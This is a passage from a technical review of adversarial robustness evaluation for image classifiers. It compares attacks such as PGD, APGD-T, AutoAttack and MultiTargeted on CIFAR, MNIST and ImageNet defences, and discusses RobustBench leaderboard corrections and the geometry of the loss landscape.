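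| Dataset and network | Cross-entropy | DLR | APGD-T | Drop from the loss | Drop from the targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28-10 | 70.28% | 68.23% | 67.29% | 2.05 | 0.94 |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-70-16 | 73.48% | 71.61% | 70.73% | 1.87 | 0.88 |
| SVHN, WideResNet-28-10 | 68.27% | 66.21% | 64.02% | 2.06 | 2.19 |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet-28-10 | 44.06% | 39.59% | 38.81% | 4.47 | 0.78 |
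| CIFAR-100, WideResNet-70-16 | 48.12% | 43.92% | 42.70% | 4.20 | 1.22 |
| Tiny ImageNet, WideResNet-28-10 | 37.43% | 32.52% | 31.28% | 4.91 | 1.24 |

Measured robustness falls by an average of 4.5 points over the six networks, 3.3 from changing the loss and 1.2 from adding targets. On the first CIFAR-10 network, changing the loss breaks 205 more images and adding targets breaks another 94. On the smaller CIFAR-100 network, changing the loss breaks 447 more and adding targets another 78. SVHN is the only dataset on which adding targets matters as much as changing the loss.

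The loss lowers measured robustness by close to two points on all three networks with ten classes and by 4.2 to 4.9 points on the three with 100 or 200. The larger drop with more classes fits how cross-entropy works, since it spreads the attack over every wrong class, but three networks of each kind are too few to establish a rule.

The two changes also differ greatly in running time. APGD takes the same time with either loss. APGD-T took 5.1 to 7.2 times as long as one untargeted run, less than nine times because images that break early are dropped. On the first network it needed an extra 1,662 seconds to break 94 more images, or about 18 seconds per additional image. For a test that uses cross-entropy, replacing the loss is therefore the improvement that adds the least computation. Variant A+, which changes the loss during a run, recovers much of the remaining gain without extra runs.

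The last column reflects both the use of targets and the extra runs, because APGD-T has nine times as many runs as the untargeted attack. On four other models, Al-Najjar and Jelasity gave the untargeted attack five restarts, so APGD-T took only 1.7 to 1.9 times as long. APGD-T still lowered robust accuracy further than the untargeted attack did, by 1.03 points on a CIFAR-10 model and by 0.59 and 1.33 points on two CIFAR-100 models. These gaps are about as large as those with a single untargeted run, so most of the gain seems to come from the targets.

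As in the tests of Pan and colleagues, the targeted attack alone came very close to AutoAttack. Seven of the networks that Al-Najjar and Jelasity tested with a limit of 8/255 appear on the RobustBench leaderboards for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. On six of them, robust accuracy under APGD-T was within 0.04 points of the listed AutoAttack result, sometimes above and sometimes below. On the seventh, a CIFAR-100 model called MeanSparse that blocks part of the gradient, it was 0.27 points lower. The small differences on the other six are partly due to chance. On three networks, robust accuracy was 0.01 or 0.02 points higher under APGD-T combined with the cross-entropy run than under APGD-T alone. With the same random starts, adding a second attack cannot reduce the number of images broken, so the starts must have changed between the two tests.

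### Smaller gaps with a Euclidean limit

The drops are much smaller when the limit is on the Euclidean length of the whole change, set here at 128/255, or about 0.5 with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. On a CIFAR-10 WideResNet-28-10 trained for this limit, accuracy was 84.45% with cross-entropy, 83.86% with DLR and 83.63% with APGD-T. On a WideResNet-70-16, it was 85.63%, 85.20% and 84.85%. The drop from cross-entropy to APGD-T is about 0.8 points on both models, compared with almost three points for the same architectures under a per-pixel limit.

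Part of the reason is that fewer images can be broken under the Euclidean limit. On the smaller network, APGD-T broke 11.5% of all test images under this limit and 25.2% under the per-pixel limit. The cross-entropy run also did proportionally better, breaking 7% fewer images than APGD-T under the Euclidean limit and 12% fewer under the per-pixel limit. Targeted runs add little under the Euclidean limit, since they broke only 23 more images on the smaller network and took eight times the computation, or about 89 seconds per image.

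Scionis and colleagues found a larger shortfall under Euclidean limits, but they used a different measure. They plotted robust accuracy across all perturbation sizes and scored AutoAttack by the area it removes from under the curve, as a percentage of the area removed by the best results from a large pool of attacks. On 13 defences, AutoAttack scored 98.3% to 99.7% with a per-pixel limit and 93.7% to nearly 100% with a Euclidean limit. They ran AutoAttack at only ten sizes per model and joined the points with straight lines. Where the true curve falls below these lines, this overstates the remaining accuracy, so some of the shortfall may come from the interpolation rather than the attack.

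### ImageNet

Comparisons of PGD with AutoAttack on recent ImageNet models have mostly used small samples. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) reports accuracy under 100-step PGD and AutoAttack on 1,000 validation images, with a perturbation limit of 4/255. On 11 of its models, AutoAttack lowered accuracy by 2.3 to 6.0 points more than PGD did, and by 3.3 points more on average. The largest gap was on a WideResNet-50-2, which scored 48.4% under PGD and 42.4% under AutoAttack. If the PGD runs used cross-entropy loss, as is usual, these gaps are consistent with the drop on the CIFAR networks above.

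The choice of test images also introduces error. For another WideResNet-50-2, trained by Salman and colleagues, AutoAttack left 40.0% accuracy on the 1,000 images but 38.14% on the 5,000 images that Liu and colleagues used. This difference of almost two points is as large as many of the gaps between attacks. It does not affect comparisons of two attacks on the same images, so the differences of 2.3 to 6.0 points between attacks are more trustworthy than either accuracy alone.

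### Whether the ranking of defences changes

A stronger attack lowers the measured robustness of nearly all ordinary models by about the same amount, so their ranking mostly stays the same. Among the 30 ordinary CIFAR-10 defences of Liu and colleagues, 12 of the 435 pairs change order between PGD and AutoAttack, and no defence moves by more than two places. On CIFAR-100, two neighbouring pairs change places.

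A reversal can still matter to someone choosing between two models. Under PGD, SAT on a WideResNet-34-10 is 1.26 points ahead of OAAT on a much smaller ResNet-18 (52.95% against 51.69%), but under AutoAttack it is 0.34 points behind. A ResNet-50 from the Robustness software library is half a point ahead of the same ResNet-18 under PGD and 1.85 points behind it under AutoAttack. One pair among the 11 ImageNet models also changes order. The WideResNet-50-2 with the largest gap leads a small vision transformer by 2.4 points under PGD and trails it by 0.7 points under AutoAttack. That deficit is seven images, so the order may not hold on a larger sample.

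Masked models move much further. Interpolation ranks second of 35 under PGD and 33rd under AutoAttack. Sensible falls from 19th place to 34th.

Attacks stronger than AutoAttack now hardly change the ranking of defences. Among the 30 ordinary defences, A³ reverses only one pair, Geometry and a version of RLPE, whose robust accuracies differ by two images under either attack. Small changes can still affect places on the leaderboard, however. Six CIFAR-10 defences on RobustBench have a best known accuracy between 60% and 61%, so an attack that was especially effective against one of them could move it below several others.

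The size of the perturbation ball affects the ranking of defences more than the choice among strong attacks does. Scionis and colleagues varied the size and found that all ten of their ImageNet defences moved by at least two places under a per-pixel limit, and 17 of 20 CIFAR-10 defences moved by at least five under a Euclidean limit. They saw only one pair of curves cross above the usual per-pixel limit, so most reversals under per-pixel limits presumably happen at smaller sizes, where accuracy on unaltered images matters more.

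### The leaderboard in 2026

RobustBench lists each defence's accuracy under AutoAttack and its best known robust accuracy, which is the lowest that any accepted test has found. It ranks defences by best known robust accuracy. The CIFAR-10 list with a limit of 8/255 has 98 defended models, and for 16 of them the best known accuracy is below the AutoAttack accuracy.

Eleven of these 16 corrections come from the defences' own inventors, who added MultiTargeted runs to AutoAttack. The corrections range from 0.01 to 0.13 percentage points, or from one to 13 images. Their small size is to be expected, since APGD-T had already attacked all nine wrong classes. On CIFAR-100, MALT, which ranks wrong classes by their estimated distance, lowered the measured robustness of two networks by one and six images. The one-image drop took the top entry from 42.67% to 42.66%.

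A few corrections are far larger, and they concern models built by adding a component to a network that was already defended:

| Defence | Dataset | Original network | With the component, AutoAttack | With the component, best known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MeanSparse on WideResNet-94-16 | CIFAR-10 | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| MeanSparse on RaWideResNet-70-16 | CIFAR-10 | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
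| Neural ODE block on WideResNet-70-16 | CIFAR-10 | 66.56% | 71.28% | 64.20% |
| MeanSparse on WideResNet-70-16 | CIFAR-100 | 42.66% | 44.78% | 42.25% |

Each addition seemed to raise robust accuracy by one to five points under AutoAttack. Under the stronger test, each modified network was 0.4 to 2.4 points less robust than the original.

More restarts or more targets would not easily have exposed these errors. MeanSparse removes small variations of the network's internal features around their average, which blocks part of the gradient. The lower figures come from running the same APGD attacks with a smooth replacement for that step in the backward pass. For the neural ODE defence, which passes features through a differential equation, the lower figure includes adversarial examples computed on the original network and tested on the modified one. Al-Najjar and Jelasity also attacked what appears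 to be the CIFAR-100 MeanSparse model. APGD-T left 44.51% robust accuracy, and adding five untargeted runs reduced this to 44.31%, two points above the best known value.

Restarts did help against one defence, k-winners-take-all, which keeps only the strongest features in each layer. Its robust accuracy was 18.50% under AutoAttack and 7.40% under one run of APGD on cross-entropy plus 30 restarts of Square Attack.

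The top CIFAR-10 entry is therefore the plain WideResNet-94-16 at 73.71%, and MeanSparse on the same network is second. The AutoAttack column alone puts a different model first. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026), a study of how much ordinary accuracy defended models lose, uses that column and names MeanSparse models as the most robust on both CIFAR datasets. This choice has little effect on the study's main finding, which is about accuracy on unaltered images.

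The same disagreement seems to exist on ImageNet. Bunzel ranks a MeanSparse version of a Swin-L transformer first by AutoAttack accuracy alone, with 62.12% at a limit of 4/255. Wang, writing in June 2026, lists a Swin-L from Xu and colleagues first on RobustBench and a MeanSparse ConvNeXt-L sixth. The most likely explanation is that RobustBench has corrected the ImageNet MeanSparse figures too.

The leaderboard is also incomplete. Its newest model dates from 2024, according to Bunzel. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024) reports 71.0% on ImageNet under AutoAttack for a network with a billion parameters, well above Bunzel's top entry. The leaderboard is missing new attacks too. RobustBench still lists 73.71% as the best known accuracy of the leading CIFAR-10 model, although Pan and colleagues' constraint-relaxation attack broke 12 more images.

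## What the extra adversarial examples show about the loss landscape

Each extra image that a stronger attack breaks is one on which a weaker search failed. On some images, the search probably failed because the loss surface inside the perturbation ball is rugged, with many separate peaks that trap gradient ascent. But a search can also fail when the logits have no curvature, when the surface is smooth but the loss is the wrong one, or when the gradient is missing, so a failed search alone does not show that the surface is rugged.

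### Several maxima without curvature

Restarts that end at different points do not show that a network is curved, because this can also happen when the logits are linear inside the ball. In that case, the margin loss is the maximum of $K-1$ linear functions, one per wrong class, and each can be highest at a different corner of the ball. A ten-class model can therefore have up to nine peaks. For this linear case, the theorem of Gowal and colleagues guarantees success with one run per wrong class.

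Linear logits also limit the number of separate regions of error. If class $t$ has a higher logit than the true class at two points, the logit difference $L_t$ is positive at both and, because it is linear, along the whole line segment between them. The points where $L_t$ is positive therefore form a single connected region, so a ten-class model has at most nine such regions, one for each incorrect class.

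Leaving ties aside, finding more than nine peaks of the margin loss for one image would prove that the logits are not linear. But a run may not end at a peak. Doldo and colleagues often saw PGD with a fixed step size fall into loops on the edge of the ball, some much longer than two steps. If the best value of a pixel lies between two positions the run can reach, the run jumps back and forth across it. With 20 such pixels, runs could stop at about a million ($2^{20}$) different points around one peak, so there can be far more endpoints than peaks.

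The loops do say something about curvature. With linear logits, cross-entropy and the margin loss are both convex, and a convex function lies above its tangent:

$$L(x') \ge L(x) + \nabla L(x) \cdot (x' - x).$$

A sign-gradient step moves each pixel value in the direction of its gradient or, at the edge of the ball, not at all. The dot product of the gradient and the step is therefore never negative, and it is zero only if no pixel with a nonzero gradient moves. If the logits were linear throughout the ball, the loss would rise with every step that changes the image, and the run could never return to an earlier point. If a run does return to one, the logits must be nonlinear somewhere in the ball, though perhaps only slightly.

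Doldo and colleagues found no loops in the interior of the ball. They suspect this is because nearly all of a high-dimensional cube's volume lies close to its surface. On CIFAR-10, the chance that a uniformly random point has none of its 3,072 pixel values within the outer 1% of the allowed range is less than one in a trillion.

### How close trained models come to linear

Gowal and colleagues tested linearity directly. They took ten test images, drew 100 random points from the perturbation ball around each, and computed the gradient of every logit at every point. For each image and logit, this gives a matrix whose 100 rows are the gradients. If the logit is linear, all the rows are the same.

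The singular values of such a matrix show how many independent directions its rows span. When all the rows are identical, only one singular value is nonzero. For two gradients of equal length at an angle $\theta$, the ratio of the smaller singular value to the larger is $\tan(\theta/2)$, which is 0 for parallel gradients, 0.18 at 20 degrees and 1 at 90 degrees. Gowal and colleagues sorted the singular values, divided them by the largest and plotted how fast they fall.

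The values fell steeply for three adversarially trained CIFAR-10 models, so these models are close to linear near the test images. The values fell more slowly for the MNIST models. Among those, a small network was closer to linear than two larger ones, one of which was the model of Mądry and colleagues.

The test has two weaknesses. First, a model with a single nonzero singular value need not be linear, although Gowal and colleagues write that it is. For example, a logit that depends on one weighted sum of the pixels, and rises, dips and rises again as that sum grows, has parallel gradients everywhere, so it passes the test but can still trap a run. Second, the test uses random points, which barely move the logits (as the comparison with output-diversified starts showed), so it reveals little about the points an attack visits.

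*Adversarial Training is a Form of Data-dependent Operator Norm Regularization* (2019) found that in adversarially trained models, the linear approximation at the clean image stayed accurate even in the adversarial direction, up to about the perturbation size used in training. Normally trained models were much less linear. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found a similar result for networks with ReLU activations, which set negative values to zero. These networks are made up of linear pieces, and the paper counted the pieces along straight lines through the input space. Networks trained to resist attack crossed up to five times fewer pieces for the same change in input.

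*Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* (2024) takes two random points in the ball and compares the loss at a point between them with the value a straight line would predict. Over 10,000 ImageNet images, the average squared error was about a hundred times smaller for two robust models than for a normally trained one. But a robust model's loss also changes less inside the ball. Dividing a function by ten makes this squared error a hundred times smaller without changing the function's shape, so some or all of the difference could come from scale.

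Melamed and colleagues avoid the problem of scale by dividing the change in the gradient by its size at the clean image:

$$\alpha = \frac{\lVert \nabla N(x_0) - \nabla N(x_0 + v) \rVert}{\lVert \nabla N(x_0) \rVert}.$$

Here $N$ is the network, $x_0$ the clean image and $v$ the displacement. A linear model has $\alpha = 0$. For a robust ImageNet transformer and a robust CIFAR-100 network, $\alpha$ was measured at 100 equally spaced points on the way to the edge of the ball. It stayed very small in random directions but grew larger in the direction of the gradient, as small deviations added up. The average $\alpha$ was nearly the same for both models, although an ImageNet image has 49 times as many pixel values.

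Most networks in these tests are thus nearly linear on most images, but the images that separate weak attacks from strong ones may be exceptions. For one ImageNet image that AutoAttack failed to break, Melamed and colleagues found that the logits followed the linear prediction less closely on the way to the adversarial example. They conjecture that this is because an adversarial example for this image is hard to find. Pan and colleagues broke ten CIFAR-10 images that 100 reruns of AutoAttack never broke, which also suggests that hard images tend to have more curvature. AutoAttack aims a run at each of the nine wrong classes, which would be enough if the logits were linear and the loss were the plain logit difference. However, the rescaled loss in AutoAttack's targeted runs could explain some of these failures, so they do not prove curvature.

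### Why restarts mattered more on MNIST

Near-linearity could also explain the reversal on MNIST, where tuned PGD beat MultiTargeted on the larger networks. Gowal and colleagues also gave MultiTargeted nine times as many runs. The table gives robust accuracy with 1,000 steps per run.

| MNIST model | PGD, 180 runs | MultiTargeted, 20 runs per class | MultiTargeted, 180 runs per class |
|---|---|---|---|
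| Mądry and colleagues | 88.49% | 88.89% | 88.45% |
| Gowal and colleagues, same size | 91.98% | 92.96% | 92.05% |
| Gowal and colleagues, small | 74.13% | 73.56% | 73.11% |

MultiTargeted needed nine times as much computation to match PGD on the two larger networks, but it outperformed PGD with equal computation on the small network, which was the most linear of the three.

Suppose only one wrong class is reachable for some image. Let $q$ be the chance that a run aimed at that class succeeds, and $p$ the chance for a run on the margin loss. MultiTargeted with 20 runs per class beats 180 ordinary runs when

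$$(1-q)^{20} < (1-p)^{180}, \quad\text{or}\quad q > 1 - (1-p)^9,$$

which is about $9p$ when $p$ is small. In a linear model $q$ is 1, so separate targets win easily. On a curved model, a single logit difference can have several peaks of its own, and knowing the right class helps less. In the extreme case, $q$ and $p$ are both 0.01. Then 180 ordinary runs succeed 83.6% of the time and MultiTargeted 18.2%, because it spends 160 of its runs on classes that the model cannot be made to predict.

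Gowal and colleagues ran PGD and MultiTargeted on MNIST with 1.8 million gradient evaluations per image. Of the images for which at least one of their attacks found an adversarial example, PGD missed three and MultiTargeted missed 25. On CIFAR-10, MultiTargeted missed fewer than PGD.

The evidence for the explanation comes from three MNIST networks and a linearity test on ten images. Tuning favoured PGD and could account for part of the reversal, but PGD had the same advantage on CIFAR-10 and still lost there.

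### A hundred thousand runs with similar losses

The results of Mądry and colleagues seem to contradict this. They did 100,000 runs per image on five images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10. The final cross-entropy values were close together, with no outliers, for both normally and adversarially trained networks. This seems to suggest that much higher maxima don't exist.

However, cross-entropy does not determine the prediction. With ten classes, an image with a loss between 0.69 and 2.30 may be classified correctly or incorrectly, so a successful run may end at a lower loss than the failed ones. Liu and colleagues examined the images on which their SDM attack fooled a ResNet-34 and PGD did not. The average cross-entropy was 1.03 at SDM's adversarial examples and 1.19 at the points where PGD failed. In a histogram of final losses, such successes would not appear as outliers to the right of the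 main group.

Rare successes are also hard to see because their bars are very short. If one run in 1,000 breaks an image, 100,000 runs include about 100 successes, and a bar for 100 runs is 0.5% as tall as a bar for 20,000. Five images are a small sample, too. On recent networks, about 3% of all test images survive one PGD run on cross-entropy but not stronger attacks, and a random sample of five images has an 86% chance of containing none of them.

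Uniformly random starts have nearly the same logits, so most of the 100,000 runs climb toward the same few classes and are not independent tests of what the model can be made to do. Mądry and colleagues report that two endpoints were still about as far apart in pixel space as two random points in the ball, and that the angle between them was about 90 degrees. The loss was convex along the straight line between two endpoints, with a dip in the middle.

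The dip can occur even with linear logits, because cross-entropy is then convex along every line. The angles between perturbations are better evidence of curvature. If the logits are linear with independent random weights of equal size, the best perturbations toward two different wrong classes make an angle of about 70 degrees, because both lower the true class's logit. The best perturbations toward the same class are identical. Angles near 90 degrees suggest that the logits are curved, or that many pixels hardly affect the loss and small fluctuations determine their final values.

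Mądry and colleagues noted that their experiment does not rule out isolated maxima with a much higher loss. They conjectured that other gradient attacks would do little better than PGD, and as a rough prediction this has held up well on adversarially trained models. Their CIFAR-10 network had a robust accuracy of 45.8% under 20-step PGD, and the strongest later attacks lowered it only to about 44%. The conjecture does not hold for every image, since those attacks broke nearly 200 more images than PGD did.

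### Recent attempts to map the maxima

No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have counted the loss maxima in the perturbation ball of a defended model. Two papers from 2026 examine how adversarial examples are arranged on undefended models.

In *Large-scale Testing Global Optimization Methods with Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, Zarzecki and Arabas (2026) argue that the attack's optimization problem has many local optima. Their local search raises one randomly chosen pixel value at a time and keeps the change if the objective does not fall. Once the model misclassifies the image, the search stops raising values and shrinks each change as far as it can while keeping the image misclassified. They ran this search with up to 1,000 random seeds per image, and the resulting perturbations differed in their pixels, size and objective values.

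Different runs can end at different adversarial examples even if there are no separate optima. Take a linear model with two pixels that errs when $d_1 + d_2$ exceeds 1. One run may stop near (0.4, 0.6) and another near (0.2, 0.8), depending on the order in which each picked the pixels. Both points lie on the same straight boundary, and the search could move along it from one to the other. The endpoints differ because the search stops at the boundary, so they don't show how many peaks lie beyond it.

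Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *MoCo-EA*, tested whether separate adversarial examples are connected. They ran 40-step PGD twice on the same image from different random starts and joined the two resulting perturbations with a curve. They adjusted the curve to keep the cross-entropy high along it and checked 50 points on it. In 25 test cases each on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, with a limit on the change per pixel, every point checked on every curve fooled the model. On ImageNet, so did every point on the straight line between the two perturbations.

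This fits the observations of Mądry and colleagues. The loss can dip between two peaks while the prediction stays wrong, so many local maxima may belong to one connected region of misclassified inputs. For a tester, the size of that region matters more than its number of peaks, since one misclassified point is enough for the attack to succeed. Kim and colleagues offer a geometric reason for this connectedness but no proof. Neighbouring linear pieces of a ReLU network share a border, and a misclassified point on the border usually has misclassified points on both sides.

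Undefended networks are an easy case, however. PGD usually fools them by a wide margin, so mixtures of two perturbations are likely to fool them too. Connectivity may also be a very general property, since *Input Space Mode Connectivity in Deep Neural Networks* (2024) found low-loss paths between different inputs of the same predicted class even in untrained networks. On a defended model, where adversarial examples are rare, the regions of error could still be small and separate.

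Kim and colleagues attacked one robust CIFAR-10 network with a population of 30 perturbations that they combined along such curves. The attack broke 40.5% of the 8,703 images the network classified correctly, against 40.3% for AutoAttack in their test. That leaves a robust accuracy of about 51.8%. In 2022, Yamamura and colleagues had measured a lower 50.75% on what appears to be the same network, using five runs of their conjugate-gradient attack. The search along curves therefore gives no sign that the landscape has regions gradient attacks cannot reach.

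### The Diversity Index

Yamamura and colleagues also tried to measure how widely a search explores. Their Diversity Index treats the last ten points of a run as the nodes of a graph, and is computed as follows:

1. Choose a distance $\theta$ and connect every two points that are at most $\theta$ apart.
2. Compute the graph's global clustering coefficient $C$, the share of connected triples of points that form a closed triangle. A graph that consists only of separate, fully connected groups counts as $C = 1$.
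3. Take $h(\theta) = 1 - C$ and average it over all distances from 0 to $M$, the largest distance between two points of the ball:

$$\mathrm{DI} = \frac{1}{M}\int_0^M h(\theta)\, d\theta.$$

Suppose three points lie on a line at 0, 1 and 2, and $M = 4$. For $\theta$ below 1 no points are connected, and for $\theta$ of 2 or more the three points form a triangle, so $h$ is 0 in both ranges. In between, the middle point is connected to the other two, which are not connected to each other, so $h$ is 1. The index is therefore 1/4. If the points are at 0, 0.1 and 2 instead, $h$ is 1 only for $\theta$ between 1.9 and 2, and the index falls to 0.025 because two of the points are so close together.

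However, the index can be 0 even when points are far apart. Three points that are all equally far from each other have an index of 0 at any distance, because they become connected at the same $\theta$. Independent random points in thousands of dimensions are all nearly the same distance from each other, so ten random restarts would have an index close to zero, although they cover the ball about as widely as ten points can.

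Yamamura and colleagues plotted the index for ACG, their conjugate-gradient attack, and for APGD, averaged over 10,000 images. For each dataset, they used the model on which the two attacks' success rates differed most. ACG had the higher index during the search, especially while its steps were large, and APGD's was low from early on. APGD also moved less per step and lost more of its movement to the projection at the edge of the ball.

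The experiment that switched between ACG's directions and plain gradients partway through a run also tested whether diversity caused the extra successes. Switching to plain gradients lowered the index, but the success rate hardly changed no matter when the switch happened, so diversity late in the run was evidently not needed. Switching from plain gradients to ACG's directions raised the index if done early enough, but gained little over APGD.

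The first, large steps are therefore decisive, but the experiment changed their direction and diversity at the same time, so it cannot show which one mattered. It also used only MMA, the model on which ACG's lead over APGD was unusually large.

Other evidence suggests that spreading a search out in pixel space is not enough. Uniform random starts are far apart in pixel space but recover few missed images, while starts with different logits recover many more. When ACG succeeds and APGD fails, ACG also tends to end on a different class from APGD. The number of classes a search tries would therefore probably predict its success better than the distances between its points.

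In 2024, Yamamura and colleagues counted how many different classes ranked as the strongest wrong class during a run. ReACG tried more classes than ACG and was usually stronger. The usual order was reversed on a CIFAR-10 defence that combines two networks, where robust accuracy under the margin loss was 69.42% with APGD, 69.78% with ACG and 70.10% with ReACG. Even there, ReACG broke some images that APGD did not.

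### Trapped runs, wrong losses and missing gradients

A tester with two attacks can often find out why one of them failed. If attack A fails on an image and attack B succeeds, the tester can compute A's loss at B's adversarial example. If the loss is lower there than at the point where A ended, the problem is the loss itself, because it ranks a correctly classified point above a misclassified one. If the loss is higher there, A's search stopped short, either at a local maximum or because it ran out of steps.

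Liu and colleagues made this comparison for PGD on cross-entropy and found that, on average, the loss caused the failures. SDM, which uses a better loss, broke about 91% of the images that PGD missed and another attack broke. On the remaining 9%, PGD is more likely to have stopped at a true local maximum, although SDM may also have failed on them for other reasons.

The ResNet-34 results roughly separate the effects of search and loss over the whole test set. APGD, with ten runs of 50 steps, broke 0.73% of the test images that a single 500-step PGD run had missed, while PGD broke fewer than 0.03% that APGD had missed. APGD seems to have used cross-entropy too, so most of this gain should come from better search. SDM broke another 1.51% that APGD had missed. On this network, the loss thus accounted for about twice as many missed images as the search did. In the comparison of cross-entropy,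 DLR and targeted runs on newer networks, the loss likewise accounted for more of the gap than the choice of targets did.

Gradient masking differs from both because the gradient gives the search no direction. Kim and colleagues built a clear case by rounding every pixel value of the input to the nearest fifth of the full range. This makes the gradient zero almost everywhere, and the sign of zero is zero, so a PGD run stays at its random starting point. PGD broke 13.5% of the 7,510 correctly classified images, probably little more than random noise would break. The population search, which does not need a usable gradient, broke 53.8%.

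The adversarial examples were there all along, and the failure of PGD says nothing about the number of peaks. (The figure for AutoAttack in this test is 0.0%, which is hard to believe. The suite includes Square Attack, which also works without gradients.)

### What attacks cannot rule out

Failed runs of an attack give information only about that attack's chance of success. If 100,000 independent runs all fail on an image, then with 95% confidence each run has at most a 3 in 100,000 chance of succeeding. This limit applies only to runs with the same loss, steps and distribution of starting points.

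In the three-class example, 100,000 runs from uniformly random points would all fail, but half of the runs that began with the two steps of output-diversified initialization (ODI) succeeded.

A tester can map the loss surface exactly only in small parts of the ball. Along a single line, a tester can compute every linear piece of a ReLU network and so find every error on that line. But no practical number of lines covers a ball with 3,072 dimensions, so showing that an image has no adversarial example requires a mathematical proof for the whole ball.
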